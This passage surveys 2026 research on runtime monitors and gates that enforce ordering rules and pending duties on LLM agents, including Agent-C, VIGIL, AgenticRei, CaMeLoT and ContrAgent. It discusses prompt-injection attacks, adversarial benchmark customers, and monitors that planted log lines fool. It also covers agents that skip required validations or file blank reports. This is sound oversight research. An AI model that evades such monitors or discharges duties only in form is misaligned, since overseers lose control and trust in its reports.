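A rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of a database. In one example, a shop's customer service agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. The rule uses Before and requires that the search for the customer's email address succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to that customer. An agent that identifies one customer and then looks up another's order breaks the rule.

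To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy all the rules. If none could, the trace is a bad prefix, and Agent-C rejects the call. For example, Agent-C rejects an order lookup if the agent hasn't yet identified the customer, because identifying the customer afterward wouldn't satisfy the rule.

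Agent-C also steers the model towards a compliant call. If it has access to the model's internal probabilities, it can discard the rejected part of the output and generate a different call from that point. Commercial providers usually don't give that access, so for their models Agent-C has to prompt again from the beginning.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate After with files: once an agent has opened a file, it must later close the same file. This is the port rule with files in place of ports:

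After(open(port = p₁), True, close(port = p₂), p₁ == p₂)

"True" means that the rule applies to every port number. When the agent proposes to open port 22, the solver finds a compliant continuation in which the agent closes the port in the next step, so Agent-C allows the call. After every later call, the agent could still close the port in the next step, so the rule never causes Agent-C to reject a call.

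The rule has an effect only when the model produces a final answer without a tool call. Agent-C then adds a special end event, after which no more calls can occur, and runs the solver again. If port 22 is still open, no solution exists, so Agent-C ends the session in an error state and withholds the final answer from the user. Under the published rules for the loop, the model gets no further turn to close the port.

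Agent-C's central theorem holds for every session that reaches the safe end state, but it doesn't cover sessions that end in the error state or in which the agent hangs. Agent-C can therefore express a duty even when there is no later action to block until the duty is done, but it can't make the agent perform that duty. Calling all five statements means of enforcing "temporal safety properties" is too broad, because three of them express liveness properties.

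For the evaluation, Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, in which a language model plays customers of a shop or an airline. It has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each setting, they added 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer tries to get something the rules forbid. The table gives the shop results. "Useful" means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule, and "harmful" means that the adversarial customer succeeded.

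| Agent | Ordinary tasks without violations | Useful | Adversarial tasks without violations | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |

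The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the gate enforces the same rules the test uses to judge the agent. The column for useful results is more informative. Agents completed more tasks with the gate, even though one might expect it to get in their way, and the smallest of these three models gained the most. But tasks took longer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with the gate and 333 without it.

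These results provide little evidence about future duties. Kamath and colleagues discuss two policies in detail, and the gate can check both before a call. One requires identifying the customer, and the other requires sending refunds to the original payment method or a gift card.

### VIGIL and the recorded run

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a solver, but its rules come from agent skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, scripts and tool descriptions that a company can give an agent for a task such as editing spreadsheets. The instructions often contain rules that nothing enforces. VIGIL translates these rules into a formal policy and checks the agent's calls against it.

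The main example comes from software for self-driving cars. The agent has to find moving objects in a dashcam video. It first estimates the camera's motion, so that any remaining motion belongs to other objects. The rules require the agent to validate this estimate before a later step uses it. In the recorded run, each call looked harmless on its own, but the agent never validated the estimate. It validated only the final output, which had the right format but depended on that estimate.

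VIGIL expresses the rule with its "precedence" form, which allows an action only after another has happened. A variable ensures that the agent validated the same estimate it now wants to use. Other forms ban an action outright, or ban it from one event until another. The last form can express the safety part of the tightened port rule: after an *open*, there can be no further *open* until a *close*. VIGIL can enforce all of these forms by refusing a call.

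The language can also express future duties. A "response" rule requires a later action, so the port rule becomes "every *open* of port x has *close* of port x as a response". A bounded response requires the action within a fixed number of events. Because the limit is set in events, not minutes, an agent that hangs never reaches it.

Unlike Agent-C, VIGIL's solver treats the trace as complete and anything not in it as not having happened. This is the right way to find a missing validation, but during a run it would make every *open* a violation, because the matching *close* can't be in the trace yet. Li and colleagues therefore wait until the run ends to check pending obligations. In practice, both systems give the same result when an agent opens port 22, tests it and stops without closing it.

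| Agent's step | Agent-C | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|
| *open(22)* | Allowed, because a *close* could still follow | Allowed, because the duty is left until the end |
| *test(22)* | Allowed for the same reason | Allowed for the same reason |
| Ends the session | Ends in the error state | Reports a violation and identifies *open(22)* |

In both cases, port 22 is still open. If the agent hangs after the test, neither system reaches the last row.

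VIGIL may also misreport a duty when the agent never performs the required action. A language model translates a skill's instructions into rules, and it may use only names and values that appear in the run. VIGIL rejects any clause it can't match to these and reports it as unsupported. If the agent never closed a port, *close* may not be among the available names, so VIGIL could report the duty as unsupported instead of violated. Under the formal definition of VIGIL's rule language, however, the missing action would match nothing, and the rule would correctly count as violated.

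Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which they had labelled 72 by hand as violations and 80 as compliant. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two gates that check one call at a time, and with a language model that read the whole trace and gave a verdict.

| System | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
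| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The evaluation of VIGIL included only runs in which the researchers could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events, or could establish that the agent had complied. VIGIL may do worse on less clear cases. In one violation it missed, a script created an archive without a password and immediately deleted the original file. The rules required a check between the two steps, but both took place inside the script, where VIGIL couldn't observe them. VIGIL also raised a false alarm when the agent moved a single appointment, because the translation of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar had dropped the word "bulk".

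A second study covered 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them. One Databricks skill tells agents to stop if a command-line program is too old, but the agent continued without a successful version check. VIGIL checked a replay in which harmless stand-ins had replaced external programs, so the study shows which calls it would have blocked but does not demonstrate blocking in live use.

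VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per labelled run. Translating the instructions took 4.05 of those seconds, which a company could avoid by storing the finished policy. The solver took 0.27 seconds.

The examples that Li and colleagues give as typical of their labelled runs include transferring data only to approved destinations, validating an archive before deleting its source, and delivering spreadsheets without formula errors. As with Agent-C, these are not open-ended duties, because each involves an action that a gate can refuse (the transfer, the deletion or the delivery).

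### A duty that comes back with the tool result

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, which is designed for duties that arise because a gate has allowed an action. It is built on Rei, an older policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and duty. In the paper's central example, an agent may install software on a company's computers but must then notify the chief information security officer (CISO).

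The permission in the policy contains a link to the duty. Rei calls this link a "provision", although in access control that word usually means a condition that must hold beforehand.

| Step | What happens | Does it depend on the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent attempts to install a program, and AgenticRei intercepts the call | No |
| 2 | The policy engine permits the installation and returns the attached duty | No |
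| 3 | An obligation manager records the duty with a deadline | No |
| 4 | The installation goes ahead, and the agent receives the result together with the text of the duty | No |
| 5 | The agent notifies the CISO | Yes |
| 6 | If the deadline passes first, the manager triggers an escalation | No |

AgenticRei enforces the permission, since the agent can't install anything that the engine refuses. It also guarantees that the duty is on record before the agent receives the result, but it announces the duty without enforcing it. The agent reads that it must notify somebody only after the program is installed, and what it does next depends on how the language model responds to its prompt. Joshi and colleagues likewise describe the creation of duties as deterministic and their discharge as behaviour that the system monitors through deadlines and later audits.

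They also write that the installation is permitted only if the notification duty "is accepted", but the process they describe has no step in which the agent accepts it. In the earlier example from Hilty and colleagues, the government agency signed a statement before it received the citizen's record. AgenticRei could similarly require the agent to acknowledge the duty before the installation, and a gate could enforce that. But a language model's acknowledgement would offer little assurance, so it might make more sense to get one from the team that runs the agent.

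The deadline is more useful to the company than the announcement. Because the obligation manager runs outside the agent, it can escalate a missed deadline even if the agent has hung, which neither Agent-C nor VIGIL can do. If the escalation goes to the CISO, the CISO still learns of the installation, but later than the policy intended. However, the printed policy doesn't specify a deadline for the notification. Another example requires an agent to report certain payments to the US authorities within 15 days, but the time limit appears only in a comment for human readers. The manager must therefore get its deadlines from somewhere else.

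It also has to detect when the agent has fulfilled a duty. A call to a messaging tool shows that the agent sent something, but not that the message was about the installation or reached the right person. Joshi and colleagues say it is unresolved what evidence should suffice, but they propose that the CISO's system issue a signed digital certificate when it receives a notice. AgenticRei would store the certificate next to the duty. For the payment report, a receipt from the authorities would serve the same purpose. Rei also has "dispensations", which waive a duty, such as the payment report when the other party is legally exempt.

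For each decision, the prototype checks permission and looks up duties in under 10 milliseconds. This figure doesn't measure how often agents go on to send the notice.

For this duty, the company doesn't have to rely on the agent. A useful notice needs to name the agent, the program and the computer, and the intercepted call contains all three. AgenticRei could send the notice itself once the installation has succeeded, which would be proactive enforcement. Joshi and colleagues say they are working on automating duties as far as possible. Alternatively, the gate could refuse the installation until the agent has notified the CISO of its plan, but the CISO would then also hear about installations that fail.

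### Whether Rego and Cedar lack obligations

Joshi and colleagues support their design with the claim that Rego and Cedar, two widely used policy languages, have no obligation construct. Wu and colleagues' comparison of the two languages supports the narrow claim that neither has obligations built in. They describe Cedar as a language of rules that permit or forbid a request, with denial as the default. Rego is more flexible because it can return a structured decision instead of a plain yes or no. A Rego policy could therefore return "allow" together with "notify the CISO", and a system using Rego could handle that obligation if the application recorded the duty, tracked the deadline and recognised when the duty was discharged.

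The abstract of Joshi and colleagues' paper goes too far in including the older standard XACML among systems that only permit or prohibit. XACML has obligations, as Wu and colleagues note and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. Their narrower objection there is that XACML attaches instructions to a decision but doesn't track whether they are discharged or breached. XACML also addresses these instructions to the enforcement point, the program that carries out the decision, rather than to whoever made the request. This may be the better choice for a notice that a simple program can write, because the company controls that program's code and doesn't have to rely on a language model to follow the instruction.

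## Checking the plan, holding the end of the run and reading the log (2026)

A gate never refuses a call under the port rule, because the agent could still close the port in a later step. But most agents' tasks end, and then there are no later steps. In several systems published in 2026, "eventually" therefore means "before the task is finished".

### "Eventually" in a run that ends

In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi published a version of temporal logic in which every trace is finite. In this version, F close is true at a point in the trace if the agent closes the port at that point or later, before the trace ends.

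Changing the logic doesn't by itself give a blocking monitor anything to refuse, because *open, test* violates the port rule only if the run stops there. The monitor needs an action that marks the end and that it can refuse. Let *finish* be the agent's declaration that its task is finished. The rule "no finish while the port is open" is

G(finish → ¬(¬close S open))

The part in the inner brackets, "no close since an open", is true exactly while the port is open.

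A trace violates this rule if the agent declares the task finished while the port is open, and nothing that happens later can change that. The prefix up to this *finish* is therefore a bad prefix, which makes the rule a safety property. The monitor can also prevent the *finish* action, so the rule meets the stricter condition of Basin and colleagues, which the 30-minute deadline failed.

The new rule and the port rule require the same thing of a run that ends in *finish*. The new rule is weaker overall because it requires nothing of a run that never reaches a *finish*.

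Declaring a task finished is different from ending the run. Hamlen and colleagues showed that a monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce "close the port before the run ends", because terminating the program ends the run. A monitor that refuses *finish* keeps the run going. For this to work, the program around the language model has to treat any text without a tool call as a request to finish and pass it to the gate. If the gate refuses, the program has to run the model again with the reason. Agent-C also checks pending duties when the model tries to finish, but then ends the session in an error state.

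Like the rule about checking out files, this one blocks an action until the agent has met its obligation. But nearly every agent has to finish its run, while some may never need to check out a second file.

Rules that only set the order of actions don't require an agent to finish its task. In an example from *MENTOR* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against temporal rules, an agent may not book a trip until it has checked the distance. An agent that checks the distance and then stops complies with this rule without booking anything, so MENTOR also has rules that require the agent to fulfil its duties before the run ends.

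### Four runs under the finishing rule

The table applies the rule to four runs. The last one uses the version for faults, "no finish while a fault is unreported".

| Run | What the agent does | What the gate does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty done | *open, test, close, finish* | Allows every step | Port closed |
| Endless loop | *open, test, finish, test, finish, ...* | Refuses every *finish* | Port open |
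| Crash or exhausted budget | *open, test*, then nothing | Has nothing to refuse | Port open |
| Duty done in form only | *fault*, blank *report*, *finish* | Allows every step | Nobody knows about the fault |

The gate is most useful for an agent that would otherwise forget the duty. The agent tries to finish, learns that port 22 is still open, closes it and finishes. The gate only refused the first attempt to finish, but that refusal led the agent to close the port.

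An agent that loops forever complies with the rule because it never finishes. If the firewall rejects every *close*, the gate will refuse every *finish*, and the agent will be stuck. The company could let the agent fulfill the duty by handing the problem to an engineer, or have the gate hand it over after three refusals.

Some duties should also lapse. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) treats a user's approval of an action as a duty to carry it out within a fixed horizon. Its ledger of pending duties reflects the user's latest decision, so an action is removed if the user no longer approves it. An agent fails the test only if it leaves out an action that was still approved and feasible. A finishing rule could use the same conditions, so that an impossible duty doesn't keep the run from ending.

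The company can partly protect itself against an agent running out of steps. If the platform stops every agent after 50 steps, the gate could refuse everything except *close* from step 49 onwards while a port is open. This is another safety rule on actions the gate controls. But an agent that spends its last two steps proposing more tests still leaves the port open, and so does one that crashes at step 20. The company needs permissions that expire or an enforcer that acts by itself to close the port in these cases.

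A blank report gets past this gate, and would also get past one that blocks all other work until the agent reports. For the port, the gate can check the effect itself. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* counts an action as complete only if there is a witness, such as a condition on the system's state that establishes the effect. A gate could similarly query the firewall to check whether port 22 is closed, instead of looking for a *close* call in the trace. No comparable query shows whether a report describes a fault well enough.

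### CaMeLoT: checking the whole plan first

If an agent must write its plan before acting, a program can check the plan for missing duties before the agent opens anything. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in restricted Python. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't call tools. As CaMeL executes the plan, it checks each tool call separately.

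Static analysis can usually check little of what an AI agent will do, because the agent chooses its actions as it goes. CaMeL removes that obstacle by making the model commit to a complete plan in advance, though the plan can contain conditions that depend on later results.

CaMeLoT works as follows:

1. It parses the plan and divides it into tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops.
2. It turns each part into a few states of a finite-state model. A conditional, for example, gets one transition for each branch.
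3. It labels the states with facts such as which tool the plan calls there, which tools it has already called, and whether an argument comes from an untrusted source.
4. nuXmv, a program that examines every path through such a model, checks each rule.
5. If some path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the language model in ordinary language and asks for a new plan. It repeats the process until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out.

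The rules are in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic for systems with several possible futures. In CTL, A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". The port rule becomes

AG(open → AF close)

After a plan opens the port, every possible continuation must reach a *close*. If the plan opened port 22, tested the connection and ended, nuXmv would return the path *open, test, done* as a counterexample, and the language model could repair the plan by adding a *close*. Nikolaou and colleagues note that linear temporal logic would have been enough for the examples in the paper.

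Their own example is an agent that does the work of a junior analyst in a security operations centre. It reads alerts, investigates them and, with approval, may cut a computer off from the network. One rule has the same form as the port rule: if the agent creates an incident ticket, it must later resolve the ticket or escalate it to the incident response team.

They wrote a compliant plan by hand and made seven faulty versions, each breaking one rule. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans in response to requests designed to cause mistakes.

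| Faulty plans | CaMeLoT caught | CaMeL caught |
|---|---|---|
| 7 written by hand | 7 | 1 |
| 4 written by the model | 4 | 0 |

The comparison uses a simplified CaMeL, and Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules they knew it couldn't express. Two of the seven faulty plans left out a required action. One never resolved or escalated its ticket, and the other never isolated the computer. The other five took actions in the wrong order or used untrusted data.

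In one plan the model wrote, the agent created a ticket and left it open for the day shift. CaMeLoT counts only the plan's own steps, so it rejected this one. The day shift might well have resolved the ticket, which would have satisfied "eventually" in its original sense. The rejection was still correct because the example's policy requires the agent to deal with the ticket before finishing, but a company that relies on handovers would need a different rule.

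A larger test compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. For 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. On the other 75, the two systems gave the same result 59 times, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tool calls. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only during the run. Repair was switched off in this test except to replace code that CaMeLoT couldn't handle, and the tests with faulty plans measured only whether CaMeLoT caught them. The evaluation therefore shows that counterexamples expose missing steps, but not how often a language model repairs its plan correctly.

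CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model selects from ten templates, such as "action a requires a later action b", and an ordinary program translates the selection into CTL. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, this produced exactly the right set of required state-changing actions. In 20 further cases, the derived rules accepted all 20 correct plans and blocked all 20 faulty ones, but only one of these cases used the template for a duty that follows a trigger.

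### What the model of a plan leaves out

A loop can make CaMeLoT reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it. Consider a plan that tests a connection to several computers:

```
open_port(22)
for host in hosts:
    test(host)
close_port(22)
```

The list of hosts is finite, so the plan reaches the last line unless something fails. But CaMeLoT doesn't represent the list's length. Its model allows either another round or an exit after each round of the loop, so it includes the path *open, test, test, test, ...*, on which the agent never leaves the loop to close the port. Because of this path, AF close is false after *open* and the plan fails the check.

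Nikolaou and colleagues accept that treating loops this way may block some safe plans. They don't discuss liveness rules separately, but the problem is worse for these rules than for bans. An extra path breaks a ban only if it contains the forbidden call, whereas any loop between the trigger and the required action breaks a liveness rule. Model checkers can avoid this with a fairness condition, which excludes paths that stay in a loop forever, but the published description of the translation doesn't include one. The hand-written plan for the security centre contains no loops, so it didn't test this weakness.

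A fairness condition wouldn't help if the duty were inside the loop. For example, a plan might open several ports and then loop through a list to close each one. Because the model allows the loop to run zero times, it includes a path on which the plan closes no ports.

The model can also miss real violations. The ticket rule refers to calls to the tools that create, resolve and escalate tickets, not to particular tickets. A plan that creates two tickets and then resolves only the second satisfies the rule, since a call to resolve a ticket follows both creations. A plan that opened ports 22 and 443 and closed only 443 would pass for the same reason. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out values, so it may block too little.

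### A planned call can still fail

CaMeLoT proves that the plan contains a call to close the port. It treats the tool as a black box, so its model moves to the next state whether or not the firewall would accept the command. If the firewall returns an error, the plan still meets the obligation in the model, even though the port remains open.

CaMeL may also refuse the call during the run. A plan that passes CaMeLoT's check must still pass CaMeL's own checks, some of which depend on facts that aren't available in advance. If CaMeL allows *open* and later refuses *close*, its refusal causes the violation that CaMeLoT's check was meant to prevent. A company that uses both should make sure that the checks on a duty are no stricter than those on its trigger.

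Robots have a similar problem. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), on controllers generated automatically from a specification, finds that requiring a robot to always eventually reach one of its programmed outcomes is insufficient when some of the robot's capabilities can fail. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that a later version of CaMeLoT could describe what each tool requires and achieves. This would make the model more accurate, but a tool could still fail to work as described.

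*Soteria* (2026) combines both approaches in this section. Before the run, it checks that every successful path through the plan contains the required later actions. When the agent completes the task, *Soteria* checks again for outstanding duties. In one of its examples, an agent that writes a file must read it back to confirm the result.

Toolathlon, one of the benchmarks used to test Soteria, includes this rule. With Soteria, agents based on four models broke no rules, but completed only 9.3 to 18.6 per cent of the tasks. The best agent without any safeguard completed 30.2 per cent, or 11.6 per cent when runs that broke a rule counted as failures. Soteria also needs a new plan after each user message, which made it more expensive than all its competitors on conversational tasks.

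### A contract with a duty still open

Many agents don't write a complete plan, so their supervisor has to follow the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a supervisor called ContrAgent, which builds on open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work.

Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a company service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent gives refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, ContrAgent can report a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

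ContrAgent evaluates "eventually" over finite traces and distinguishes a guarantee that has not yet been met from one that can no longer be met.

| Point in the run | Would the rule be satisfied if the run ended here? | Status of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| After *open* | No | Active |
| After *open, test* | No | Active |
| After *open, test, close* | Yes | Active |
| Session over, port still open | No | Failed |

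During the run, ContrAgent blocks only actions that would cause a permanent violation, so an open port never leads to a refusal. At the end of the session, it sends the agent a list of all pending duties and asks the agent to perform them. If the agent still doesn't, ContrAgent marks the contract as failed. Xiao and colleagues describe no further step, such as closing the port for the agent or refusing to let the session end.

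A stricter form of contract requires the duty to be the agent's next action. Once the trigger occurs, ContrAgent tells the agent to perform the duty and blocks any other action. This suits a payment that the agent must confirm, but not a port opened for a test, because the agent would have to close the port before running the test. An agent that stops after the trigger still leaves the duty undone.

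ContrAgent's main live test used SOPBench, in which agents follow written procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The table shows average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each area.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
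| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 models. ContrAgent would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent without a component that recognises injected text.

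These results show that ContrAgent is good at refusing calls, but not how often an agent performs a forgotten duty after the final reminder, which a company would need to know for the port rule. Four short traces in the paper's appendix illustrate rules that a check on single calls would miss, but they also concern only calls that a monitor can refuse. The closest evidence comes from the healthcare tasks in SOPBench, where the completion rate fell from 90 to 83 per cent with ContrAgent. The agent received a message explaining why its call was blocked and could have tried again, but didn't. An agent may ignore a reminder about an open port in the same way.

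ContrAgent can also apply contracts to finished runs. Xiao and colleagues used 4,464 recorded conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service benchmark on which Agent-C was tested. Across the benchmark's three areas, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final result in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks. It did not complete any task four times without breaking a procedural rule, mostly because of a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, it completed 59, 26 and 19 per cent of tasks in the three areas four times without a violation. A benchmark that checks only the final result would miss such violations, including neglected duties that did not affect the result.

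### Replaying agent logs through MonPoly

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well MonPoly, an existing log monitor, detects attacks on agents. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC through it. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

A program first sorted the tool calls into types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names. MonPoly then checked five rules.

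| Type of action that needs an earlier approval | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destructive | Delete, cancel |
| Removing a protection | Disable, unlock |
| Financial | Transfer, pay |
| Sending data out | Share, upload |
| Changing a device or its settings | Set, execute |

The rule for destructive actions is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a))

where ONCE means "at some time up to now". The other four have the same form. Kekatos and colleagues call all five "obligations", but they are provisions, because each requires an approval before the agent acts. None of them requires the agent to do anything afterwards, and an agent that opens a port and leaves it open wouldn't break them. The study therefore doesn't measure how well MonPoly, or any other monitor, detects missed future duties in agent logs.

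For GPT-4o on AgentDojo and for the attacks in STAC, the results were as follows.

| Recorded runs | Number | Runs in which a rule was broken |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |

The first two percentages are recall, the share of attacks that the monitor catches. The study doesn't report the monitor's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and STAC has no harmless runs, so precision can't be calculated from it. The study's reported precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.84 measure how well the program sorted 54 tool names. Precision in practice depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a successful attack, a monitor with the AgentDojo rates would raise about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones, a precision of roughly 2 per cent. Kekatos and colleagues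 accept that the rules are suited to choosing runs for human review, not to blocking calls automatically.

The cause is the logs, which contain almost none of the approvals the rules check for. AgentDojo has none in 6,899 runs, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rule "a transfer needs an earlier approval" therefore flags every transfer, and a list of keywords would give the same result. MonPoly isn't the cause, since two other monitoring programs and the group's own checker flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks as it did.

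A more specific rule, which flagged a transfer only if the recipient hadn't appeared earlier in the account's records, did better. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. But an attacker could plant one line that looked like an account record, and the monitor then accepted 94 per cent of the transfers it had previously flagged. This attack stopped working when the monitor accepted only recipients that appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent had made, and the other results didn't change.

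Monitors for future duties would have the same weakness. If an attacker can plant a log line that looks like a successful *close*, the monitor will mark the duty as fulfilled. A monitor for the port rule should therefore take its evidence from the firewall.

Researchers could use such recordings to study missed duties. If the end of each recording counts as *finish*, the order of the calls is enough to check whether a duty was still pending. Checking a deadline such as 30 minutes would require time stamps, which neither collection has. The researchers would need tasks in which one action creates a duty to perform another, and someone would have to identify those duties by hand before they could measure how many the monitor finds.

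### Duties that outlast the run

The finishing rule doesn't suit a duty that falls due after the agent finishes. Suppose an agent copies a customer's record, and the company needs the copy for 30 days and must then delete it. If the agent can't finish while the deletion is pending, it must delete the copy too early or stay active for a month. The company could instead require the agent to schedule the deletion before it finishes. A gate can check that the deletion is scheduled, but something else has to make sure it happens.

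Some duties pass from one agent to another. For example, one agent may open a port for a second agent, which is supposed to close it. If a gate keeps the first agent from finishing until the port is closed, that agent may wait a long time. If the gate lets it finish, someone has to add the duty to the second agent's list, because a monitor that sees only the second agent's run won't find an *open* there and so won't register a duty to close the port.

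Other duties depend on people or events that no agent controls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for agents that plan medical evacuations. According to the paper, the monitor can't express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" because all its rules concern the past or the present. The policy also requires the evacuation of urgent casualties within an hour. The monitor turns this into a rule that the aircraft may launch only if the casualty was reported within the past hour. As written, the rule would block a flight that is ready 61 minutes after the report, although a late evacuation is better than none. It also wouldn't detect an agent that never launches a flight.

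An agent may also never notice a duty. If it overlooks the line about a failing disk when it reads a server's log, it records no fault. Its plan then contains no trigger without a response, the gate lists no pending duty when the agent asks to finish, and a monitor that checks the trace afterwards detects nothing missing.
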